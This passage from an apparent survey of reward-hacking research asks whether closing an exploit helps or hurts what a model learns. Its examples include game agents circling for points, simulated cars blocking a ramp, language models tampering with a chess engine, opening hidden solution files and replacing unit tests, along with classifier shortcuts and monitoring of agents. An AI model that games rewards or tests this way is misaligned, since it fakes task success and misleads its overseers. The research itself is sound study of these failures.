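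On any of these accounts, a score can rise a lot without the reward teaching the model any new mathematics. A study of suppression therefore needs fresh test problems and, ideally, a control trained on random rewards. Otherwise, a gain after researchers close an exploit may come from the model using a better answer format or recalling more memorized material.

Memorization could affect the results on Miracle Steps. Mang and colleagues tested a Qwen3 model on benchmarks that include AIME 2024 and MATH-500, and *Spurious Rewards Paradox* found signs of memorization in the closely related Qwen3-8B. A model that has memorized an answer can jump straight to it, which looks like a Miracle Step. Rewarding the reasoning may have taught the model to derive such answers, or to recall the published solution along with the answer. Testing the model on problems written after its release would help distinguish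 these explanations.

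## Games and simulated control

The most famous examples of reward hacking come from games, and many are older than today's language models. People usually retell them because the exploit was strange, and leave out what the agent did after someone closed it. The original reports often omit this too. Simulators can provide much better evidence than these stories because their designers can specify the true reward exactly, train one agent on it and another on a flawed proxy, and compare the two.

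### The boat race

The best-known case comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). Most people would say the aim of the video game CoastRunners is to finish a boat race ahead of the other boats. But the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress. OpenAI's agent found a lagoon where it could turn in circles and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It crashed into other boats and repeatedly caught fire, yet it scored about 20% more on average than human players.

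The race shows that an agent can get a high score through behavior that nobody wanted. OpenAI suggested several remedies, including human demonstrations, human feedback and training on similar games, but reported no run after a fix. We therefore can't tell from this example whether suppressing the behavior would have made the agent better or worse at racing.

The boat's exploit also differs from the programming exploits in how much reward it earned. On the LeetCode problems, a hack earned the same reward as an honest solution, so a model had less reason to hack as it got better at programming. In CoastRunners, circling in the lagoon earned more than the agent could have got by completing the course normally, so getting better at racing wouldn't have removed the incentive to circle.

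DeepMind (2020) explains the failure as a problem with reward shaping, which is giving an agent some reward on the way to a goal instead of only at the end. Shaping can change which behavior earns the most reward unless it is "potential-based", meaning that the extra reward equals the change in some measure of progress, such as the distance left to the finish. A boat that circles then loses on the way back whatever it gained on the way out. Such a reward would have made circling in the lagoon worthless, but that alone doesn't mean the agent could learn the course.

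### What agents did after a repair

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of surprising behavior by AI systems, several of which describe what happened after a repair. The accounts give no before-and-after scores, so they are suggestive at best.

In the simplest success, an agent playing Pokémon Red earned reward for reaching screens unlike any it had seen, which its developer hoped would make it explore. It stayed in the starting town instead, where moving water, flowers and characters kept producing new images. The developer raised the threshold for how different a screen had to be, and the agent began to explore the rest of the map. It could already walk, and walking to new places still earned reward, so it had an easy way to earn reward as intended after the fix.

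In a simulated game of hide-and-seek, fixing one exploit led to real skill but didn't end reward hacking. Two teams of agents played in a playground with walls, boxes and ramps. The playground originally had no edges, so the hiders picked up a wall and ran away behind it indefinitely. The researchers enclosed the area and penalized agents for leaving it. Hiders then learned to block doorways with boxes, and seekers learned to use ramps to get over the walls, which were the kind of strategies the researchers had hoped for. With more training, both teams also found new exploits. Seekers learned to "surf" on top of boxes, and hiders learned to push ramps out through the walls of the playground.

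In StarCraft II battles, agents earned reward for damaging enemy units. Some of those units have shields that recover over time, so the agents let the shields recover and damaged them again instead of finishing the enemy off. Other agents in the same project left the area in which the training software controlled them. The game's own, fairly competent AI then took over and won their battles, so the reward rose while the agents learned almost nothing about fighting. Dharna and colleagues say this happened after the team had fixed the shield problem. But a researcher's own account in the same paper places it in the first experiments without reward shaping, so it may not have been a response to the fix.

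Researchers can also close an exploit by making behavior easier for human evaluators to judge. In one early experiment with human feedback, a simulated robot hand learned to hover between the camera and an object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The researchers stopped this by adding visual cues that made depth easier to estimate. The account includes no information on how well the hand could grasp afterward.

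### Larger agents and sudden drops

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, were the first to study the problem systematically across several simulators. They used four environments:

- highway traffic in which the agent controls a few of the cars
- a COVID-19 epidemic in which it sets the level of restrictions
- a patient with type 1 diabetes, to whom it gives insulin
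- the Atari game Riverraid, in which it flies a plane

In one study, researchers wrote nine flawed proxy rewards for simulated environments and trained agents on them. The largest agents had hundreds or thousands of times as many parameters as the smallest. With five of the nine proxies, larger agents earned lower true reward, and in four of those cases the drop was sudden.

One of the sudden drops happened in a simulation of cars joining a highway from a ramp. The true reward was based on average commute time, but the proxy used average speed. Small agents merged their cars into the traffic, which slowed the other cars slightly. Agents above a certain size stopped their cars on the ramp and never merged. Average speed rose because the many cars already on the highway could drive faster, but the people stuck on the ramp never finished their commutes. A developer who had tested only the smaller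 agents would have had little warning of this.

This happened even when the proxy wasn't obviously bad. In most cases the proxy and the true reward were positively correlated, including in the behavior of the trained agents.

Pan and colleagues also made agents more capable in ways other than increasing their size. Giving an agent finer control over a car's acceleration left the proxy reward about the same but lowered the true reward. In Riverraid, one proxy gave too little weight to smooth flying. Making agents larger did not lower the true reward under this proxy, but when the researchers trained an agent for longer, the true reward rose at first and then fell.

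This looks like the opposite of the LeetCode result, where models hacked less when they could solve more of the problems. The difference is probably that blocking the ramp, like circling in the lagoon, earns more reward than doing the task well, and only the larger agents discovered this. Whether greater ability protects against an exploit therefore depends on whether the exploit earns more reward than success does.

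Pan and colleagues also tested monitors that compare an agent's actions with those of a smaller, trusted agent. None worked on every task, and each monitor they highlighted scored below 60% on at least one. The score is how often the monitor ranked a bad agent as more suspicious than a good one, so guessing would give 50%.

The study trained every agent on a proxy, so it has no exploit-free baseline, and it did not retrain any agent after repairing a proxy. It shows how much hacking can reduce genuine task performance, but not how much of that loss a repair would recover. Later work in the same environments addresses both questions.

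### Staying close to a reference policy

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan tested a form of suppression that doesn't require anyone to know what the exploit is. In *Correlated Proxies* they start from a reference policy, an existing way of behaving that is acceptable but not ideal, such as an imitation of human driving. A proxy like average speed works well enough for ordinary driving. It breaks down in situations that ordinary driving seldom produces, like a car parked indefinitely on a ramp. So they penalize the agent for spending its time in situations that are rare under the reference policy:

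objective = average proxy reward − λ × √χ²

χ² = sum of (agent's share² ÷ reference policy's share) − 1

The sum runs over every pair of situation and action. A pair's "share" is the fraction of time spent in it, with later steps counting for less. λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose there are only two combinations, and under the reference policy cars stand still on the ramp 1% of the time. If the agent's cars do so 2% of the time, √χ² is about 0.10. If they do so half the time, it is about 4.9. The agent can make small changes with almost no penalty, but a strategy built on a rare situation incurs a very large one.

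The theory also says how strong the penalty should be:

λ = σ × √(1 − r²)

Here σ is the spread of the proxy rewards under the reference policy, and r is the correlation between the proxy and the true reward. The required λ is 0.44σ for a proxy with a correlation of 0.9 and 0.8σ for one with a correlation of 0.6. With λ at this level, an agent that maximizes the objective gets at least as much true reward as the reference policy, but it may not get more.

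The table shows the median true reward over five runs, using the best λ for each environment. Higher rewards are better, so −1.15 is better than −2.28. In the fourth environment, a robot waters tomatoes on a small grid, and it can exploit the reward by standing in a sprinkler that makes every tomato look watered.

| Environment | Reference policy | Proxy, no penalty | Proxy with penalty | Trained on true reward |
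|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Epidemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Without the penalty, every agent did far worse than the reference policy. In the first three environments, training had started from that policy, so the agents lost acceptable behavior they already had. With the penalty, all four beat the reference policy.

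The insulin task shows that the true reward is the designer's choice. Pan and colleagues treated the cost of treatment as the true reward and the patient's health as the proxy. *Correlated Proxies* reverses these roles, so its hacking agent saves money on insulin at the expense of the patient's health.

### New skill or an acceptable old one

Whether the penalized agents learned anything or just stayed near an already decent policy seems to depend on the environment. The penalized agent closed about 84% of the gap between the reference policy and an agent trained on the true reward in traffic, and about 86% in insulin. Gains this large would be hard to explain if the penalty had only held the agents near the reference policy.

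 The penalty still let the agents find better ways to drive and to dose insulin, as long as those ways passed through familiar situations.

In the epidemic simulation, the penalty closed only about 11% of the gap. The best policy there may rely on situations that the reference policy rarely produces, in which case the penalty would rule out the improvement along with the exploit. The tomato result is weaker evidence of learning than it looks. The reference policy there was an agent trained on the true reward, with a 10% chance of a random move added to leave room for improvement, so the penalized agent may have gained mostly by leaving out the random moves.

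Results also depend on the penalty strength, λ. The researchers picked the best value using the true reward, which a developer usually can't do. In traffic, the true reward collapsed to −54.35 with a penalty a quarter as strong as the best one. The strongest penalty they tried gave −1.85, still better than the reference policy. But for insulin, the strongest penalty gave −113.3, well below the reference policy's −72.6, although in theory a penalty that strong should prevent this. The theory assumes an exact penalty and a perfectly optimized agent, but in practice a classifier has to estimate how unusual each situation is.

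Language model developers use a related penalty, which compares the model's actions with those of a reference model. This penalty usually worked less well in the simulators. An agent that gives slightly less insulin at every step takes nearly the same actions as the reference policy, but the patient's blood sugar gradually drifts far outside the healthy range. In the insulin simulator, penalizing differences in actions gave a true reward of −74.8, slightly worse than the reference policy. The two penalties are equivalent for a chatbot that writes a single answer, but they can differ for agents that take many steps.

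### Repairing the reward itself

A penalty leaves the faulty proxy in place. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* instead corrects it and then measures how the retrained agent behaves, using the same traffic, epidemic, insulin and tomato environments. The method repeats four steps:

1. Train an agent on the current reward.
2. Show a judge pairs of attempts, one by this agent and one by a reference policy, and ask which is better.
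3. Learn a correction to the reward from the judge's choices.
4. Add the correction to the original proxy and train again.

The correction mostly lowers the reward for bad behavior that the proxy had scored too highly, and changes the reward as little as possible where the proxy already matched the judge.

In all four environments, agents trained on the repaired reward outperformed both the reference policy and agents trained with the penalties from *Correlated Proxies*. This is stronger evidence that suppression can lead to new skill, because the method uses the reference policy only for comparison and doesn't force the agent to stay close to it. The method still matched or beat the alternatives when the reference policy was an untrained network.

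The comparison with the penalties isn't quite fair, because the repair used the judge's choices and the penalties didn't. The judge was also a simulation that chose based on the true reward, with some random error, whereas real people might miss the same problems that the proxy fails to capture. Each result is an average of only three runs.

The method used to repair the reward made a big difference. Other methods that learned corrections from the same kind of judgments were often unstable, and sometimes produced worse agents as they collected more judgments. Even the best method left the reward exploitable in the insulin task, where much longer training on the repaired reward eventually made the agent worse.

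### Moving the coin

An agent can also learn a shortcut when the reward has no flaw. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used CoinRun, a simple game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and is rewarded only for reaching a coin beyond enemies and obstacles. During training the coin was always at the far right, so running right worked as well as seeking the coin. When the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent generally ignored it and ran skillfully to the end of the level.

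This isn't reward hacking, because an agent that misses the coin gets no reward, but it raises the same question about suppression. The researchers trained several agents, each with the coin placed at random in a different share of the levels. Random placement in just 2% of levels greatly improved the agents' pursuit of the coin, and larger shares helped more.

Running right probably failed in an even smaller share of the training levels, because an agent that runs right often hits the coin by accident. In a follow-up paper, also called *CoinRun* (2023), a baseline agent got a randomly placed coin in 55.50% of levels, and an agent trained in the usual way did only slightly better, at 59.13%. If accidents were as common in the original experiment, running right would have failed in under 1% of the training levels.

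Such a small change probably worked because the agent could already jump, avoid enemies and cross a level, and only had to learn where to go. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level later found them throughout the level.

Adding a little variety to training isn't always enough to stop agents from relying on a shortcut. Langosco and colleagues also trained agents to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze. When they varied the cheese's position within a larger region around the corner, the agents got better at finding it elsewhere, but they kept relying on its usual location until the region was quite large.

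### Games with no honest way to win

In all these cases the agent had some honest way to earn reward once the exploit was gone. That may not be true of a chess experiment that Palisade Research published in 2025, in which language models had to play against a stronger chess engine. Some tampered with the game instead of trying to outplay the engine. According to *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, the researchers gave the agent access to the full code and had a language model review its actions. The experiment measured whether models would cheat and didn't train them, so it doesn't show how a model would develop with the exploit closed.

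Chess ratings give an idea of what would happen. Under the standard Elo system, a player's expected score per game, with a draw counting as half a point, is:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(rating gap ÷ 400))

A model rated 1,200 points below the engine would score about 0.001 per game. If only wins earned reward, a GRPO group of eight honest games would contain a win less than 1% of the time, so the model would learn nothing from nearly every group. Closing the exploit would cut its win rate to almost zero without changing how well it plays chess.

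A weaker opponent would fix this. Against one rated 400 points above the model, the expected score is about 0.09, and up to half of the groups would contain a win. The model would then have legitimate successes to learn from, as with the easier LeetCode problems. Weaker opponents would also measure improvement better, since a model can get much better at chess and still lose every game to a top engine.

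The dungeon game NetHack poses the same difficulty. Winning is so rare that rewarding it alone gives an agent nothing to learn from, so developers usually train on the game's score. According to Dharna and colleagues, many high-scoring agents in a 2021 competition stayed in the early levels and killed monsters for points. Removing the points would stop this but also remove nearly all the reward.

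Most of the puzzles and games in *Hack-Verifiable Environments* can be won without cheating. In some, the researchers hid a file containing the solution. OpenAI's o3 opened it in 29.1% of its three-game series and won 74% of the games in which it didn't cheat. The figures for Grok 4.1 Fast were 56.3% and 66%. Both models could clearly win without the file, but these win rates may overstate how well they would do if it were removed. Models generally cheated more on harder puzzles, so the games without cheating were probably easier than average.

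Models were more likely to keep using the hidden solution when they could remember earlier games. Three of the models played ten games of Wordle in a row with this memory, and they often took several games to find the solution. Once a model had used it, it almost always did so again, even in games it might have won otherwise.

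## Shortcuts in image and text classifiers

The CoinRun agents learned a rule that worked in training and failed once the coin moved. Classifiers, models that sort pictures or texts into categories, often learn such rules too. Many experiments measure how suppressing such a rule affects a classifier's accuracy, and these experiments are easy to repeat many times.

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define a shortcut as a rule that does well on standard tests but fails under more demanding conditions. One of their examples is a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on X-rays from new ones. It had learned to recognize the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and used how common pneumonia was there to make its predictions.

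Waterbirds, a widely used test case, is a set of pictures that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues made by combining photographs of birds with new backgrounds (*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, 2019). The classifier has to tell waterbirds from landbirds. The background matches the bird in about 95% of the 4,795 training pictures, so looking for water is usually enough. Only 56 training pictures show a waterbird on land. An ordinary classifier correctly labeled 97.3% of new pictures with the same mix of backgrounds, but only 60.0% of those with the combination of bird and background on which it did worst.

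### How shortcuts compare with hacks

Like a reward hack, a shortcut lets a model score well without the intended skill, and no one can tell this from the score. In a small demonstration by Geirhos and colleagues, a network learned to tell stars from moons by their position in the picture. Position and shape predicted the training labels equally well, so nothing in the data showed that shape was the intended rule.

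A classifier learns from a fixed set of pictures, so 5% of the birds stay on the wrong background whatever it does. But in reinforcement learning, the model writes the answers it learns from, so once it starts hacking, it has fewer honest attempts to learn from.

Shortcuts in classifiers usually give the right answer. A classifier that labels birds "waterbird" whenever the background is water is mostly correct, while a language model that passes by replacing the tests may have solved nothing. So if suppressing shortcuts lowers a classifier's average accuracy, some correct answers have been lost, but a drop in a language model's raw pass rate may come entirely from removing false passes.

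### How a shortcut starves the intended feature

During training, a classifier learns less from an example the more confidently it already gets that example right. Suppose it gives each picture a score, which is positive when it favors the correct answer:

probability of the correct answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−score))

With the usual training method, the picture then changes the classifier's weights in proportion to 1 minus this probability. That factor is 0.5 at a score of 0 and under 0.007 at a score of 5. If the background alone produces a high score, the classifier can learn very little about the bird from the picture.

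Suppose the background always matches the bird and is three times as strong a signal as the bird's shape. Each training step changes the background's weight three times as much as the shape's, and that weight multiplies a signal three times as large, so the background contributes nine times as much to the score. When the score reaches 5, the background supplies 4.5 and the shape 0.5. If the two signals had been equally strong, each would have supplied 2.5. When the bird appears on the wrong background, the score is 0.5 − 4.5 = −4, and the classifier gives the wrong answer with 98% confidence.

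*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect gradient starvation. Pezeshki and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, proved a version of it for a simplified model of very wide networks with two linked features. The stronger the dominant feature is, the less the trained network responds to the other one. They give the example of a chess book that marks the best moves with red arrows. A network can get every position in the book right by learning the arrows, and then it has nothing more to learn from the book about chess. In their view, the problem is that the network doesn't learn chess, not that it learns the arrows.

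Researchers tested a remedy on handwritten digits, colored so that color matched the label 80–90% of the time in training but only 10% of the time in the test. An ordinary classifier scored 23.7% on the test. Adding a penalty on large scores, which keeps the classifier from becoming too confident in color alone, raised this to 68.4%. A classifier trained on gray digits, which serves as an exploit-free baseline, scored 73.0%. Suppression therefore closed about 91% of the gap, although the researchers tuned the penalty using the test conditions, which a developer usually can't do. The penalized classifier still learned the color rule, but it also learned the digits' shapes.

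Egashira and colleagues' arithmetic models stopped improving early for a similar reason, once adding "Certainly" earned them reward on nearly every answer.

### What a few exceptions change

In the strong-background example, the background always matched the bird. A few images where they don't match make a large difference. The table shows the average size of the push toward learning the bird for a classifier that so far uses only the background.

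| Score from a matching background | Push toward the bird, no exceptions | Push toward the bird, 5% exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.269 | 0.292 |
| 2.94 | 0.050 | 0.095 |
| 5 | 0.007 | not reached |

When the background is misleading in 5% of training images, the score of a classifier that uses only the background stops rising at 2.94, which corresponds to 95% confidence. At that point, the gradient toward using the bird is still 0.095, and half of it comes from the misleading images. Without such images, the score keeps rising and the gradient shrinks toward zero.

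LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) reach a similar theoretical result in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, which studies a small network without the simplification that Pezeshki and colleagues needed. The intended rule depends on whether two inputs differ, while the shortcut is a single third input that nearly always matches the label. If exceptions, where the shortcut doesn't match the label, become rare enough as the number of inputs grows, the network classifies almost all ordinary examples correctly and almost all exceptions incorrectly. This happens even with roughly as much data as the network would need to learn the intended rule if there were no shortcut. If exceptions remain a constant share of the data, preliminary evidence suggests that the network eventually learns the intended rule but also keeps the shortcut in a separate group of neurons.

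Two other papers from the same year agree that networks learn strong shortcuts first. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves this for the early part of training in a simplified network, provided the shortcut is common and strong enough. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) finds that a shortcut is easier to learn the more closely it follows the label.

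For reinforcement learning, this suggests including tasks on which the exploit fails. That fits Ward and colleagues' finding that inoculation prompting worked better when only half of the puzzles allowed hacking. But a few such tasks may not be enough when the model's own behavior changes the training data. Egashira and colleagues needed a perfect verifier on every other step to prevent the collapse with "python".

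### Retraining only the last layer

A bird classifier that relies on the background may still have learned to recognize the birds. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tested this by showing classifiers birds on plain gray backgrounds. The table shows accuracy for the worst-performing group.

| Training pictures with a matching background | Tested with backgrounds | Tested on gray |
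|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94% |

Even the classifier trained with no images of birds on the wrong background could identify birds almost as well as one trained without the shortcut. Its poor score on images with backgrounds came mostly from how it combined the features it had learned.

The last layer of a network combines the features that earlier layers extract by giving each a weight. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore kept the earlier layers of a classifier trained on the usual 95% data and fitted a new last layer on a small set of pictures with equal numbers from each group. Accuracy in the worst group rose from 74.9% to 92.9%, while average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2%.

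In these terms, the classifier had learned a habit without losing the ability. But it had started from a network already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, so it may have kept an old ability instead of learning a new one alongside the shortcut. The researchers also trained networks from scratch on pictures with an easy digit in the top half and a harder image in the bottom half. When the digit matched the label 95% or 99% of the time, a network given a new last layer did almost as well as one trained without the shortcut. When the digit always matched, a new last layer still worked well if the bottom half showed another digit or a piece of clothing, but not if it showed a car or truck. This suggests that networks learn the intended feature least well when it is hard to learn and the shortcut always works.

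Language models resemble the bird classifiers more closely, because they can already program before reinforcement learning starts. Hacking probably leaves much of that ability in place at first, which would explain why Beigi and colleagues' model recovered so quickly. But a model that hacks misses the improvement it would have made by practicing. The cars and trucks are a closer match for a skill the model doesn't have yet and can avoid on every attempt by using an exploit.

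Later research makes last-layer retraining look less reliable. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) tested it on medical data in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* and found that it can help the worst-performing group but leaves the classifier susceptible to shortcuts. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) finds that shortcut learning is spread across layers. Earlier layers mostly pick up the shortcut, and later ones lose information about the intended feature. A new last layer can't use information that earlier layers have discarded, so some classifiers seem to lose ability.

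### Average accuracy and the worst group

Sagawa and colleagues suppressed shortcuts by training each classifier to improve on whichever group it was doing worst on. This failed when the network could memorize every training picture, because it did well on every group during training. It worked when they stopped training early. The table compares this method with ordinary training, also stopped early. In the second task, the classifier identifies hair color and can use gender as a shortcut, and in the third, it identifies how two sentences are related and can use words like "never".

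| Task | Average, ordinary | Average, suppressed | Worst group, ordinary | Worst group, suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 93.8% | 93.2% | 6.7% | 86.0% |
| Hair color | 94.6% | 91.8% | 25.0% | 88.3% |
| Sentence pairs | 82.8% | 81.4% | 66.0% | 77.7% |

Suppressing shortcuts lowered average accuracy by 0.6 to 2.8 points and raised worst-group accuracy by far more. The drop in average accuracy is 4.1 points when compared with an ordinary bird classifier trained for longer, which averaged 97.3%. Most of that drop was avoidable, since a different setting of the method reached 96.6% on average and 84.6% in the worst group.

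Average accuracy weights each group by how common it was in training, so relying on the shortcut raises it. A small drop in average accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the classifier has become worse at recognizing birds.

### Losing useful examples

In text classifiers, some of the loss in performance comes from the way researchers suppress the shortcut. Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Mind the Trade-off*, studied tasks such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. In the training data, one sentence often follows from the other when they share many words. A classifier that relies on shared words may wrongly conclude from "The doctor was paid by the actor" that the doctor paid the actor.

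One common remedy is to train a weak classifier on the shortcut alone, then reduce the weight of every training example it gets right. Utama and colleagues instead kept all the examples at full weight but trained the main classifier to be less confident on those the shortcut could solve. If an ordinary classifier gives three labels probabilities of 90%, 5% and 5%, and the weak classifier gives the correct label 80%, their formula changes the training target to about 47%, 26% and 26%.

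The table shows accuracy in percent on familiar data and on tests where the shortcut doesn't work.

| Test | Ordinary | Reduced weight | Reduced confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs, familiar | 84.6 | 83.0 | 84.7 |
| Sentence pairs, no shortcut | 61.1 | 69.2 | 69.1 |
| Fact checking, familiar | 85.8 | 83.3 | 86.4 |
| Fact checking, no shortcut | 57.9 | 61.7 | 60.5 |
| Duplicate questions, familiar | 88.4 | 80.8 | 85.0 |
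| Different questions with similar words | 9.8 | 49.9 | 19.8 |

On the first two tasks, reducing confidence brought most or all of the benefit without hurting performance on familiar data. The researchers examined a sentence-pair classifier trained with reduced weight on some examples and found that most of its loss came from those examples, which were correctly labeled and still useful for training.

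Neither method did well on duplicate questions. The classifier could solve nearly 80% of the training examples using shared words alone, so it had few examples from which to learn anything else.

Screening out hacks in reinforcement learning usually loses less useful training data, because a hacked answer contains no correct solution to learn from. The exceptions are honest answers that a monitor flags by mistake and correct answers that also replace the tests. In Wong and colleagues' runs, keeping correct answers that replaced the tests sustained the hacking, but dropping them would have discarded good programs.

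### A proof that removing a shortcut can hurt

Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, proved that removing a shortcut can lower accuracy even when the shortcut adds no information and its removal damages nothing else. Their smallest example has two intended features, z₁ and z₂, and one shortcut, s:

target = 2z₁ + 2z₂

s = z₁ + αz₂

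The only training example has z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 0, so s = 1 and the target is 2. Many rules fit this example. Khani and Liang assume training finds the one with the smallest sum of squared weights, as gradient descent does in simple linear models.

Without the shortcut, the model learns 2z₁ and ignores z₂, which it has never seen vary. With the shortcut, it can use z₁ + s, because two weights of 1 have a smaller sum of squares (2) than a single weight of 2 (4). Substituting the formula for s gives:

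z₁ + s = 2z₁ + αz₂

The shortcut gives the model a weight of α on z₂, where the correct weight is 2. Without the shortcut, the weight is 0, which is off by 2. Removing the shortcut therefore increases the error whenever α is between 0 and 4. If α is 2, the model with the shortcut is right about every input. If α is −1, its weight is off by 3, so removing the shortcut reduces the error.

Their general theorem covers linear models with more features than training examples. Roughly speaking, removing the shortcut hurts performance when the shortcut relates to the target in the same way in the parts of the data that training covered and the parts it didn't. Removal can still hurt when the training data is balanced so that the shortcut no longer predicts the target.

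They found similar losses in real classifiers trained on 500 to 1,000 labeled examples. Removing the shortcut lowered average accuracy from 92.7% to 92.1% on pairs of digits, from 83.5% to 82.5% on photographs of celebrities, and from 90.1% to 89.0% on toxic comments. In the digit task, the classifier has to name the left digit, and the shortcut is the right digit, which matches it 90% of the time. Removing the shortcut lowered accuracy from 96.6% to 94.8% on matching pairs but raised it from 53.4% to 64.1% on pairs that didn't match. At these rates, it would raise average accuracy on any test in which more than about 14% of pairs didn't match.

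The loss on digits shrank as the researchers added training data. They also used the classifier with the shortcut to label 50,000 new examples, then trained another classifier, without the shortcut, on those labels. This recovered most of the loss on both digits and photographs.

The proof applies poorly to most reward hacking because it requires a shortcut that contains information about the answer. A function that replaces the tests contains no such information, but a published bug fix does. An agent that copies fixes might conceivably learn something about good code, and preventing it from looking them up would remove that benefit. The Qwen team's experiment with Qwen-Turbo can't show whether agents learn this way.

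### One shortcut in place of another

Most of these experiments suppress a single known shortcut. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) introduces an image dataset with two shortcuts. The classifier has to tell city cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. The background and a second object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow, each match the type of car in 95% of the pictures.

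The table shows accuracy on familiar pictures and how many percentage points it drops when one or both clues are misleading. "Balancing" means discarding training pictures until each group is the same size.

| Suppression | Familiar pictures | Drop, misleading background | Drop, misleading object | Drop, both misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.6% | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Balancing backgrounds | 92.6% | −1.3 | 36.4 | 35.8 |
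| Balancing objects | 93.1% | 60.2 | −2.5 | 62.4 |
| Balancing both | 71.1% | 4.7 | 0.3 | 6.3 |
| New last layer, balanced backgrounds | 97.4% | 9.8 | 13.6 | 58.9 |
| New last layer, both balanced | 89.7% | 10.7 | 6.9 | 45.2 |

Balancing the backgrounds eliminated the drop in accuracy from misleading backgrounds but more than tripled the drop from misleading objects. Balancing the objects had the opposite effect. Balancing both dealt with both shortcuts but lowered accuracy on familiar pictures to 71.1%, probably because it leaves only about 1% of the training data. Last-layer retraining also did much worse here than on Waterbirds. Even with backgrounds and objects both balanced, accuracy was only about 45% when both were misleading.

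Khani and Liang's theory offers one explanation. In another of their examples, a model has to produce a total of 2 from one intended feature and two shortcuts, each equal to 1. The smallest weights that do this are two thirds each. Removing one shortcut raises the weight on the remaining shortcut to 1, so the model relies on it more.

Suppressing one shortcut doesn't have to make a classifier rely more on another. Li and colleagues altered the backgrounds and objects in the training pictures and gave the classifier a separate last layer for each kind of alteration. Accuracy was 96.7% on familiar pictures and fell by only 5.9 points when both the background and the object were misleading. The method requires developers to know in advance what kinds of shortcut exist, though they don't have to label them in each picture. *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (2024), a survey of language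 models, still lists how several shortcuts interact as a problem for future research.

Substitution has the clearest counterpart in reinforcement learning of all the findings about classifiers. When Ward and colleagues penalized the one kind of tampering they could detect, their model switched to another. But a classifier can shift from one clue to another immediately because nearly every picture contains both, whereas a language model has to write an answer that uses the second exploit before training can reinforce it. If that exploit is hard to find, blocking the first one may give the model a long period of practice without exploits, as it did for the agents playing hide-and-seek.

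## What decides whether correct answers rise or fall

Closing an exploit greatly improved performance in some experiments and hardly changed it in others. The LeetCode models learned much less than they could have when the exploit was left open, but Zhang found that weak tests hardly reduced what small models learned. Two theoretical papers help explain the difference. Moya and colleagues work out when hacks displace correct answers, and Li, Pandey and Chen work out which wrong answers training favors.

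### Acceptance and the hacked share

Let p be the share of all answers that the verifier accepts, and let q be the share of accepted answers that are hacks. Then:

correct answers = p(1 − q)

hacked answers = pq

Suppose that during training p rises from 0.50 to 0.60 and q rises from 0.20 to 0.50. The average reward rises by 0.10, but the share of correct answers falls from 0.50 × 0.80 = 0.40 to 0.60 × 0.50 = 0.30.

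The rise in acceptance added 0.065 to correct answers, which is the 0.10 increase in p times the average value of 1 − q (0.65). But the shift toward hacks removed more, 0.165, which is the 0.30 increase in q times the average value of p (0.55). If q had risen only to 0.33, correct answers would have stayed at 0.40.

Moya and colleagues make the same comparison at a single moment. Reward rises while correct answers fall when:

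p × (rate of increase of q) > (1 − q) × (rate of increase of p)

A growing hacked share is therefore not enough to make correct answers fall. They can keep rising as long as acceptance rises fast enough.

Suppression can also have the opposite effect, lowering both p and q. In the Qwen team's software-engineering experiment, the monitor lowered p from 0.69 to 0.61 and q from 0.42 to 0.01, so the rate of honest successes, p(1 − q), rose from about 0.4 to about 0.6. Like any score measured while the exploit is available, p(1 − q) may change because the model's habits changed, not its ability.

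The formulas also assume that the verifier accepts every correct answer. The extra MBPP tests in Zhang's experiment rejected some correct programs, so the formulas only approximately describe training with those tests.

### Ideal training keeps the original mix

In the simplest case, q doesn't change. Developers often add a penalty that keeps a model close to its starting point. Li, Pandey and Chen use a known result about this penalty to show that, if training reaches the best possible trade-off between reward and the penalty, the accepted answers to each problem keep their original mix of right and wrong.

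For one problem, let π₀(y) be the starting model's probability of giving answer y, and let π(y) be the trained model's probability. The reward r(y) is 1 if the verifier accepts y and 0 otherwise. Training maximizes the average, over the trained model's answers, of:

r(y) − β × ln(π(y) ÷ π₀(y))

Here β sets the strength of the penalty. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one answer to another can't help, so this expression must have the same value for every answer. Solving for π(y) gives:

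π(y) = π₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β) ÷ Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Every accepted answer has a reward of 1, so training multiplies the probability of each one by the same factor, e^(1/β) ÷ Z. If the model was twice as likely to give the correct answer as the hack before training, it still is afterward.

The table shows an invented problem with β set to 0.5.

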